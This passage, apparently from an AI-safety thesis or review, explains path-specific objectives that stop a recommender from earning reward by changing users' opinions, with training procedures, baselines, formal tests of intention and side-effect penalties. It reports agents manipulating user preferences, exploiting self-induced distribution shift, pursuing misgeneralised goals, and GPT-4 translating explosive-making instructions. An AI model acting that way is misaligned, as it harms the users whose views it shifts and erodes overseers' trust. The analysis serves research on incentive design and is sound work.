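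Proposition 1 of the paper makes two claims about this arrangement. The remaining graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. And, apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the objective equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon),$$

the return the agent would get from $a$ if the delicate state went through the values it would have had under $\bar a$.

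The first claim follows from the graphical criterion for incentives. After the cuts, the only arrow into each later $Z$ comes from the $Z$ before it, so no path from $A_t$ reaches any later $Z$.

The second claim follows by induction over time steps. At step $t$ the delicate state is the same under every action, because the agent hasn't acted yet. Suppose that in the altered model it still matches its default value at step $k$. Its next value depends on $Z_k$, which matches the default by assumption; on $A_k$ and $S_k$, whose arrows are outside $G'$ and therefore carry default values; and on the same noise. These are the inputs it would have under $\bar a$, so it also matches at step $k+1$. Everything that depends on the delicate state therefore receives $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, while $a$ affects the robust state and the rewards as usual. Pearl's definition then subtracts the return under $\bar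 a$, which is the constant in the proposition and doesn't change which action has the highest value.

An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is also optimal for the ordinary return in the altered model, so Farquhar and colleagues determine its incentives from the altered graph. The graph of the real environment keeps all its arrows, so the agent can still affect the delicate state as a side effect.

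The restricted score is therefore useful for ranking actions but is a poor forecast of reward. If the recommender showed the stirring post, it would still receive 0.7. The score also describes a hypothetical situation that nobody can observe. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) showed that experiments can determine such a score only for some graphs. With a simulator, a designer can compute it directly.

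### The training procedure

Together, these definitions give a procedure for training an agent. The procedure requires a simulator, a default policy $\bar\pi$ and the agent's current policy $\pi$.

1. Observe the current state, $(s_t, z_t)$.
2. Run the simulator forward from there under the default policy, and record the delicate states $\bar z_{t+1}, \bar z_{t+2}, \ldots$ that it produces.
3. With the same noise, run the simulator forward from $(s_t, z_t)$ again, starting with a candidate action $a$ and continuing with $\pi$. At every step, overwrite the delicate state with the recorded value before computing the reward, the next robust state or the next action.
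4. Add up the rewards from this second run. The sum is the restricted return of $a$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other actions and other draws of the noise, and shift $\pi$ towards the actions with the highest average.
6. Take an action in the unaltered environment, let both parts of the state change as they will, and go back to step 1.

The overwriting has to continue to the end of the simulated run. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms save computation by looking one step ahead and adding an estimate of the resulting state's value. If that estimate comes from the real next state, it includes the action's effect on the delicate part, so the agent again has an incentive to influence that part. The second run added less than 15% to training time in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation.

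In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tried a shorter version of the procedure on two small games. It prunes the graph, assigns default behaviour to every variable that has lost a cause, and trains the agent in the pruned model.

In the first game, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an opponent who can't see its strength must decide whether to attack. The signaller gets a reward of 2 for escaping attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. Always defending, which deceives the opponent when the signaller is weak, earns 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for acting honestly. When Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow in the causal diagram from the signaller's move to the opponent's decision, only the reward for acting according to its strength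 still depended on the signaller's move, and the signaller learned to retreat when weak.

In the second game, the opponent bets on a number that only the signaller can see, and the signaller's entire reward depends on the bet. The signaller usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it could gain more from a particular wrong one. Cutting the channel removes the reward for informing the opponent along with the reward for misleading them, so every policy has the same score and the signaller learns nothing. A different method arrived at honest signalling by checking each new policy against a formal definition of deception and rejecting the deceptive ones. But it had to start from a policy already known to be safe and test every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

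### Which value to put in for the delicate state

The second step of the procedure requires the designer to simulate the whole system under a default policy. Farquhar and colleagues offer two rougher substitutes for when that isn't possible.

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state $n$ steps ahead | When it is usable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | What a trusted default policy would have produced, $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | The designer can simulate the full system |
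| State | What a separate rule for its natural development predicts, $\bar z \sim \hat p(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | The designer knows how the delicate state usually changes |
| Fixed state | Its present value, $\bar z = z_t$ | The designer can record it and expects little change |

The recommender's designer could simulate a policy of always showing calm posts, use survey data on how opinions drift among people who don't use the service, or assume that each user keeps their present opinion. All three give the same scores in this example because only the recommender changes opinions. If one user in five changed their mind whatever they saw, the stirring post would score 0.46 and the calm post 0.56 under the simulated policy, but 0.4 and 0.5 under the assumption of fixed opinions. Pearl draws much the same distinction between letting patients take their usual aspirin and prescribing a dose.

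The calm post wins either way here because it leads by 0.1 in both columns of the table. When the lead depends on the delicate state, the choice of baseline can determine the winner. Shrivastava and colleagues give a simulated problem with four actions, numbered 0 to 3. The best action is 3 when the baseline is action 0, 1 when it is action 1, and 2 when it is action 2. They leave the choice of baseline to domain knowledge. For a recommender, someone must decide what a user's opinions would ordinarily have been, and that decision may determine which posts get shown.

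Whichever baseline the designer picks, its value must not depend on anything the agent's present action affects. Otherwise, a new directed path runs from the action through the baseline to the utility, which creates an incentive to influence the baseline. Suppose the designer estimated "natural" opinions by surveying users after they had read the posts. Users who had read stirring posts would report changed opinions, and the stirring post would score 0.7 again. In general, if the delicate state is set to the value that the action actually produces, the objective is the ordinary return.

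Farquhar and colleagues add that the baseline shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy either, because the standard proofs that training converges assume an objective that doesn't change as the agent learns. Taylor's definition deliberately makes the baseline depend on the current policy. The paperclip game is an example of the trouble this can cause, because the best action changes every time the agent's policy does.

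### A person on the short path

To show a trained agent's behaviour in full, Farquhar and colleagues use a tiny environment in which an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts and the reward is 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can get past only by barging them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

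| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the long path | Reward 1, run ends | Reward 1, run ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, run ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | No further effect, reward 0 |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. To judge the agents, the paper also defines an "oracle" return, which is the reward the designers would have written if they had thought of everything. It deducts 11 for barging, so the ordinary agent's oracle return is −1.

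The restricted agent uses the fixed-state baseline. While the person is on the path, every simulated future leaves them there, even if the agent starts by barging into them. The short path therefore has no value at any step, and the agent takes the long one and earns 1. Barging first and then taking the long path also earns 1 in the simulated future, but one step later, so the agent prefers not to barge only if later rewards are discounted. Without a discount, the two plans tie, and the agent has no reason to avoid barging.

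Farquhar and colleagues also tested a clumsy version of the restricted agent, which takes a random action 10% of the time. Now and then it barges by accident, and with the person in the river it deliberately takes the short path. The paper reports these averages:

| Agent | Return | Restricted return | Oracle return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Restricted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
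| Restricted, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The figure of 1.43 is hard to reproduce. Let $V_{\text{river}}$ and $V_{\text{path}}$ be the expected returns from the two positions. If a random action is equally likely to be any of the three, the agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. Then

$$V_{\text{river}} = \frac{0.933 \times 10 + 0.033 \times 1}{1 - 0.033} \approx 9.69, \qquad V_{\text{path}} = \frac{0.933 \times 1 + 0.033 \times 9.69}{1 - 0.033} \approx 1.30.$$

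The denominators allow for moves that change nothing, after which the agent tries again. If a random action is always one of the two that the agent didn't prefer, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the same calculation gives about 9.53 and 1.45. So the return should be about 1.30 or 1.45, depending on what "random" means. Deducting 11 each time the person goes into the river gives an oracle return of 0.92 or 0.87, and both round to the published 0.9. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the argument.

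### Once the person is in the river

The agent takes the short path after an accident because the baseline is the current state, which the agent checks again before each decision. Once the person is in the river, every simulated future has them there, so the short path is worth 10 and the long one 1. If the baseline were the initial state, the simulated person would stand on the path forever, and the agent would walk the long way round an empty path. Farquhar and colleagues give the initial state as an example of a fixed state in their text, but their summary of the three baselines uses the current state.

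Farquhar and colleagues think designers will often want the agent to respond, and their own measure supports this. Once the person is in the river, taking the long path does not undo the harm. If the clumsy agent always preferred the long path, even then, its oracle return would fall to about 0.63 or 0.45, depending on how "random" is read.

The drawback is that the agent earns a higher return when it shoves the person by accident. It doesn't do so on purpose, because a shove earns nothing when the agent is choosing its action. But a designer who trained several such agents and kept the one with the highest actual return would favour clumsy agents, which earn at least 1.30, over careful ones, which earn 1. The designer therefore has to use the restricted return for selection as well. The agent also has no reason to help the person. A fourth action that pulled the person out of the water would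 use up a step and earn nothing, because its effect would run through the person's position.

Responding to the delicate state is also different from responding to signs of what it will become. A commenter on Taylor's post illustrates this with a coin toss. The AI sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip or a staple, and afterwards somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips are valuable if the button is pressed and staples if it isn't, so the AI should choose according to the coin. Under Taylor's definition, it instead makes whichever product is worth more on average, because the formula draws the button's state independently of the coin. Another commenter replied that this is what ignoring a channel means. The first commenter had a practical case in mind, an AI that notices people preparing to shut it down and winds up its work safely, but does nothing to cause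 or prevent the shutdown.

The baselines of Farquhar and colleagues lead to different behavior in this case. A policy baseline predicts whether the button will be up or down from the current state, which includes how the coin landed, so the agent makes paperclips after heads and staples after tails and still gains nothing by touching the button. A fixed-state baseline assumes that the button will stay up because it is up now, so the agent makes staples every time. A designer who wants an agent to prepare for changes it isn't supposed to cause therefore needs a model that can predict those changes.

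## Is an effect that earns no reward the same as an unintended effect?

A path-specific objective stops a recommender from earning reward by changing a user's opinion. Carey concludes that any change the recommender still causes is unintended, writing that the agent "can no longer intend to influence the user's preferences". Whether that is right depends on what it means for a computer program to intend something. Several researchers have proposed exact definitions, and most depend only on why an agent chose one action over another, so an agent can meet them without having a mind like a person's.

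### Would the agent still do it if the outcome were guaranteed?

Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain its test for intention. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to burn down the garage, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

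The test builds on earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\pi'$ an alternative, $Z$ a set of variables, and $Z_\pi$ the values they would take under $\pi$. The agent intends to influence the variables in $Z$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,U_{Z_\pi}\,] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,U\,]$$

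and no smaller part of $Z$ satisfies the same inequality. On the left, the agent follows the alternative policy, but $Z$ turns out as it would have under the policy it really chose. If that is at least as good for the agent, it had no reason to prefer its own policy apart from the effect on $Z$.

The recommender shows the stirring post and earns 0.7. If it showed the calm post and the user's opinion changed anyway, it would earn 0.8. Since 0.8 is at least 0.7, the recommender intends to influence the opinion. The only smaller set of guaranteed effects is the empty set, which fails the test because the calm post then earns 0.5, less than 0.7.

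$Z$ can contain several variables because agents often have several reasons. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits, so she would stop giving if any two were guaranteed whether or not she gave. All three therefore count as intended. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the requirement that $Z$ be as small as possible excludes this effect.

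The answer depends on which alternatives we compare the agent's choice with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is a job that pays the same and would please his parents instead. The modeller has to choose the comparison, much as the designer of a path-specific objective has to choose a baseline.

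Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence, and suggest using the single variable for someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

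### From variables to outcomes

An agent can intend to influence a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to influence whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that the intended value is the best of those the agent considers possible.

Ward and colleagues object that the 2018 definition can count an outcome as intended even when the agent has no power over it. Their example is a video recommender that earns its highest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under that definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when asleep, although nothing it shows can cause that.

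Their own definition guarantees an outcome only for particular values of the noise, and uses the smallest collection of such cases that would make the alternative as good. In the recommender example with the ten-sided die, the calm post needs clicks on seven of the ten rolls to match the stirring one. It gets clicks on rolls 1 to 5 with the old opinion, and a changed opinion would add 6, 7 and 8, any two of which are enough. So the recommender intentionally changes the user's opinion when the roll is 6, 7 or 8. The opinion also changes on the other rolls, but not intentionally, because there the change wouldn't affect whether the calm post gets a click.

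Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Carey's thesis describes this result as an equivalence, but the converse is false. For example, Bob's fire causes the loss of Alice's car, but he doesn't intend that loss.

### Additive and subtractive intent

Carey calls the intention in this test additive, because the test adds a guaranteed effect to the alternative policy. The thesis also proposes the reverse test, which takes the effect away from the policy the agent chose. Let $\pi^*$ be that policy, and assume that it earns strictly more than $\pi'$. There is subtractive intent if $Z$ is a smallest set for which

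$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{Z_{\pi'}}\,] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,U\,].$$

For the recommender, the left-hand side is 0.4, the value of showing the stirring post if the opinion stays unchanged, and the right-hand side is 0.5, the value of showing the calm post. The inequality holds, so the recommender also has subtractive intent. If the stirring post had not changed the opinion, showing the calm post would have been better.

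Both tests use the two cells of the click table that never occur. Changing those cells, while the two posts still actually earn 0.5 and 0.7, shows how much the tests can differ from each other and from the instrumental control incentive. That incentive exists whenever the agent's influence on a variable makes any difference to its reward.

| Calm post, changed opinion | Stirring post, unchanged opinion | Additive intent | Subtractive intent | Control incentive |
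| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |

When both cells are 0.6, the change of opinion adds 0.1 to the recommender's reward, but the recommender doesn't intend this effect, because it would show the stirring post with or without it. That conclusion no longer holds if the designer adds a variable for the post's appeal, which carries the post's direct effect on clicks. Guaranteeing the appeal and the changed opinion together would make the calm post worth 0.7, while guaranteeing either one alone would make it worth only 0.6. The recommender now intends to influence both, although its behaviour and rewards are the same as before.

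The last row shows the opposite mismatch. The stirring post earns 0.7 whatever the user's opinion, so changing that opinion earns the recommender nothing. There is still additive intent, because the calm post would earn 0.8 if the change were guaranteed. But it is hard to see how the change could be the recommender's reason for showing the stirring post. The additive test goes wrong by giving the calm post a bonus of 0.3 that the stirring post never received. Subtractive intent avoids this mistake because it depends on what the chosen post would lose without the change, which here is nothing.

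### Why one graph covers both intention and incentive

Additive and subtractive intent have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable $X$ to a utility. Ward and colleagues proved this for their definition, and Carey extended the result to subtractive intent.

The proof closely follows the one for the incentive. If there is no such path, holding $X$ at its value under another policy can't change the utility. Both inequalities then reduce to the claim that $\pi'$ earns at least as much as $\pi^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ earns more. If there is a path, the same model as before, in which each variable copies the one before it, has both kinds of intent. The intent is additive because choosing 0 with $X$ held at 1 earns 1, and subtractive because choosing 1 with $X$ held at 0 earns 0.

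A missing path therefore rules out both intention and incentive. When the path exists, there can be an incentive without an intention because, as the table shows, an incentive requires only some difference in reward, while an intention requires a difference large enough to close the gap between two policies.

The two can also differ because intention depends on what the agent believes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a well-known case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

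A recommender could be in a similar position. Suppose it uses the model without the arrow from opinion to click, and that this model predicts its rewards just as well. It shows the stirring post, changes opinions and gets more clicks as a result. It has a control incentive in the real environment but doesn't intend to change opinions, because its model contains no path through the opinion. For a designer, the incentive is the more useful warning, because training on real clicks will reinforce the behaviour whether or not the system represents how that behaviour works.

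### Inferring intention from behaviour

A trained system's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition of intention that needs only the system's behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, and no smaller set of guarantees would have changed it, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the belief-based definition if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every possible intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so earns strictly more reward.

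If an experimenter guaranteed that every user's opinion would change, an ordinary recommender that met these conditions would switch to the calm post, which would reveal the intention. A recommender that relied on the model without the arrow would keep showing the stirring post, earning 0.7 when it could earn 0.8, until new data corrected it.

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to published results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running there. Agents trained with coins in many different places changed course when the coin was moved, so by this test they intended to get it.

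They then tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to the user's message that guaranteed some outcome:

- A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help.
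- After instructions to get the user to say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple.
- When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 aimed for "monkey" first and then moved on, as the definition predicts for an outcome that is a means to an end.
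- A user asked for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 provided it. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused.

Taken literally, the last result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, which would put it in the same position as Louis. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case the literal reading might be correct.

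These are single conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way. The C-4 case also points to a problem that more conversations wouldn't solve. A sentence in a prompt is supposed to guarantee one outcome and change nothing else, but it also gives the model new information and may change its goal. For instance, the news about the ambulance could have changed GPT-4's assessment of what was medically safe.

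Later work generalises this objection. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a causal claim about a language model's behaviour needs an explicit account of which intervention a real action corresponds to and what else the action may affect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to those environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

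*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a less demanding approach, measuring how far a system behaves as if it had a goal at all by how well a proposed utility function predicts its behaviour. The result is a matter of degree, unlike the yes or no given by the test for intention, but it doesn't separate the effects an agent aims for from those it merely causes.

### Can a path-specific agent still intend the effect?

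Under a path-specific objective, no path runs from the post through the resulting opinion to the score, so the graphical criterion rules out both kinds of intent. Carey's claim is correct for an agent that actually maximises the restricted score.

Training may not produce an agent that pursues the reward it was given. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. A recommender trained on restricted clicks could likewise learn another goal that happened to correlate with them, and changing users' opinions might make that goal easier to reach. The designer's diagram describes only the reward, so it can't rule this out.

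The definitions also provide little information about an agent that chooses badly. If a half-trained recommender shows the stirring post when its own objective favours the calm one, the calm post is already better with nothing guaranteed. The smallest set that satisfies the additive inequality is therefore empty, and under these definitions the recommender intends nothing by its choice. This is reasonable for a mistake, but it means that a finding of "no intention" can result from poor training as easily as from a safe objective.

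The behavioural test also cannot always confirm that the intention has gone. Suppose the stirring post's click rate among users with unchanged opinions is 0.6, and a path-specific recommender takes its baseline from a simulation of always showing calm posts. Both this recommender and an ordinary one show the stirring post. If an experimenter then guarantees that every user's opinion will change, whatever the recommender shows, the ordinary recommender switches to the calm post because its click rate is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the stirring post. The path-specific recommender makes the same switch because opinions now change in its baseline simulation too.

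The two systems behave identically, and the test finds an intention in both, but only the ordinary recommender can gain by causing the change. A path-specific recommender that assumed each user's opinion would stay the same would keep showing the stirring post, and the test would find no intention. In this case, the test detects whether the agent responds to opinions, and a designer may want an agent to do that even if it has no reason to influence them. To tell the two systems apart, someone would have to examine the objective or test situations in which they behave differently.

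### Foreseen side effects and the law

In the same example, the path-specific recommender shows the stirring post to everyone, and everyone's opinion changes. Under the counterfactual definitions, this change is an unintended side effect, though a court might not classify it that way.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) derives definitions for software mainly from English and American criminal law. Direct intent covers what a person aims for and the steps they must take to achieve it. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Oblique intent covers side effects that a person foresees as virtually certain. The standard example is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. They do not want to kill the passengers, but in English law a jury may find that they intended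 the deaths, and oblique intent can be enough for murder.

A side effect can be obliquely intended even if it is unlikely overall, as long as it is almost certain if the plan succeeds. Ashton gives the example of a bomber who plants a device on a plane, knowing that such devices often fail to explode. The passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if the plane blows up as planned, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent meets several of Ashton's conditions, including the one on means to an end, but they deliberately leave out oblique intent. Under their definition, as under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, the bomber doesn't intend to kill anyone.

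Ashton's definition of direct intent is broader still, covering both the results an agent aims for and any result that it could foresee and could have made less likely by acting differently. Read literally, it would mean that Bob directly intends to destroy Alice's car, and it would leave little for oblique intent to cover. The definition clearly needs some limit. Ashton cites the legal scholar J. C. Smith's case of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the child would otherwise die. Smith proposed that nobody should count as intending a result that they act to avoid.

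For the recommender, it is hard to say who foresees the change in opinions. The legal test depends on what the accused actually expected. A recommender that learns by trial and error may never predict anyone's opinion, and under a path-specific objective it scores posts as though opinions won't respond to them. But the designers know that opinions will respond, since they wrote the objective to ignore that response. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which could matter for a company that built a system this way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also looks to the designers, applying Ward and colleagues' definition to the reasons for an algorithm's structure. On that approach, a designer who leaves opinions out of the objective to protect users still doesn't intend to change those opinions, even though the designer foresees the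 change.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid relying on intention alone by measuring blame separately. The blame for an outcome $\varphi$ starts from how much more likely the chosen action $a$ made it than an alternative $a'$ would have:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\; P(\varphi \mid do(a)) - P(\varphi \mid do(a'))\big).$$

They then reduce the degree of blame if the alternative would have burdened the agent. The probabilities can be the ones the agent should have had rather than its own, so a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug can't use that as an excuse. On this measure, someone who diverts a trolley to save five people can be fully to blame for the one death they didn't intend.

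The stirring post always changes the user's opinion and the calm post never does. Before adjusting for cost, the recommender's blame for the change is therefore 1 if it shows the stirring post and 0 if it shows the calm one, whatever the reward function. A path-specific objective lowers the blame only if it makes the recommender switch to the calm post. It does so with the original click rates, but not when the stirring post is attractive enough to be chosen even without the change of opinion.

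## What happens to the effects that are no longer rewarded?

Removing a channel from the objective makes the agent indifferent to the delicate state. The agent no longer gains by changing that state, but it doesn't gain by protecting it either, so its best action may still change it.

Suppose the recommender gets a third post, an absorbing one. Like the stirring post, it changes the user's opinion. Users whose opinion hasn't changed click on it with probability 0.6. A changed opinion raises that probability by 0.3, as it does for the other two posts.

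| Post | Opinion afterwards | Restricted score | Actual click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stirring | Changed | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Absorbing | Changed | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An ordinary recommender shows the absorbing post because it has the highest click rate, 0.9. A path-specific recommender also shows it, because it has the highest restricted score, 0.6. Every user's opinion changes in both cases.

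Farquhar and colleagues describe a realistic case of this. The content that a user finds most interesting, given their current view of the world, might also radicalise them. They call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them to future work.

A designer may still want indifference. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argues that indifference is often preferable to an incentive to preserve people's preferences, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a recommender shouldn't try to stop that.

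### Impact incentives

Carey defines a second kind of incentive to cover side effects. Take a set of variables $W$, a baseline policy $\pi'$, a function $\delta$ that measures the distance between two values of $W$, and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some value of the noise $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\delta\big(W_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > c.$$

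Suppose the recommender's baseline policy is to show the calm post, the distance is 1 if the two opinions differ and 0 if they match, and the threshold is 0.5. The path-specific recommender's only optimal policy is to show the absorbing post, which makes the distance 1 on every roll of the die, so the recommender has an impact incentive on the user's opinion. It has no instrumental control incentive, because its score doesn't depend on the opinion the post actually produces.

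The two incentives have different graphical criteria. An instrumental control incentive needs one path that runs from the decision through $W$ to a utility. A diagram admits an impact incentive if and only if the decision has a path to some variable in $W$ and a path to some utility, and these can be separate paths:

$$D \dashrightarrow W \quad\text{and}\quad D \dashrightarrow U.$$

If the decision can't reach $W$, then $W$ takes the same value under every policy and the distance is zero. If the decision can't reach a utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, and the baseline is at distance zero from itself. Conversely, if there are paths from the decision to both $W$ and a utility, let the decision be 0 or 1 and let every variable on the two paths copy it. The only optimal policy then sets $W$ to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 sets it to 0.

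This criterion can't show that a path-specific recommender has no impact incentive. The post affects opinions, and the restricted score must depend on the post, or there would be nothing to optimise. The diagram therefore allows an impact incentive whenever the objective is useful, and ruling one out requires the numbers. The original example with two posts has no such incentive, because the calm post has the highest restricted score.

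The definition is also sensitive to ties. If the absorbing post's restricted score were exactly 0.5, showing the calm post would be optimal too, so there would be no impact incentive, but a recommender that broke the tie by showing the absorbing post would still change everyone's opinion.

Carroll and colleagues use a similar definition in their 2024 paper on changing preferences. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that scores outcomes by his present preferences encourages him to become one. His preferences then change, and he is unhappy from then on. The change doesn't help the assistant earn reward,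 but the assistant can't produce the outcome it is rewarded for without causing it. Carroll and colleagues list path-specific objectives among those with this weakness.

### A recommender that changes its own users

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built to study auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause such a shift by driving some users away or by changing what the remaining ones like. The shift isn't always bad, since a collision alarm that works well also changes its own data by preventing crashes.

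A learner trained only on its immediate reward shouldn't exploit this kind of shift, since the benefit arrives later. Krueger and colleagues showed that it can do so anyway under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one game, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Agents trained on the current round's reward alone defected, as intended. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations, the agents often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the training method selected which agents to copy.

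Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, so another learner benefits from any investment. In the game, this brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping didn't work well in their recommender simulation.

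Farquhar and colleagues' version of that simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network sees a user's type, picks a type of article to show, and earns a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users who click grow more loyal and turn up more often. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see. The networks learn by gradient descent over 2,000 steps, and population-based training copies the best of them every ten steps. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as something the system may try to influence, because they considered it acceptable for a service to try to win loyalty by being good.

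They applied the restriction to the score that decides which networks to copy, and tried all three kinds of baseline:

- The fixed-state baseline scored each network as if users still had their initial preferences.
- The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed under uniformly random recommendations.
- The state baseline assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

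Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three methods kept users' preferences closer to where they had started than ordinary selection did. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. As intended, accuracy fell only slightly and loyalty shifted about as much as before. The methods needed little extra computation.

Preferences in the simulation still drifted, even though the recommender had no incentive to change them. Random recommendations caused some drift, because users always became more interested in what they saw. More accurate recommendations caused more drift, because an accurate network repeatedly shows the same user the same type of article.

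Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate and ended up increasing the drift. Farquhar and colleagues regard it as a crude policy baseline with two faults. Learners eventually return to the same copies of the environment, so the incentive is weaker but still present. The copies also diverge over time, whereas a proper baseline restarts from the current state before each decision.

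The experiment supports the claim that removing the incentive reduces drift, but only for the copying of successful networks, the part of training where the incentive arose. It provides little evidence of how much drift to expect from real users, because the simulation's rules guarantee that seeing an article raises interest in it. The results also don't show whether the remaining drift was acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues could write down the reward they really wanted in the ice-cream example, but not here, because they didn't know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

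### Penalising effects whatever their purpose

Another line of research penalises an agent's effects whether or not they help it to earn reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent with a suitable weight would walk around a vase, which costs only a little time, but would still break eggs to make an omelette.

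Whitelisting is the simplest rule of this type. The designer lists the changes that the agent may make, and the rule penalises any other. The agent then avoids breaking vases even if nobody thought of vases. An incomplete list discourages some useful actions but doesn't permit new kinds of damage. One known failure is that a simple version also penalises the agent for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to stop them. Another is that the rule misses changes that the agent's categories can't express. For example, an erased disk is still classed as a disk, so the agent isn't penalised for erasing it.

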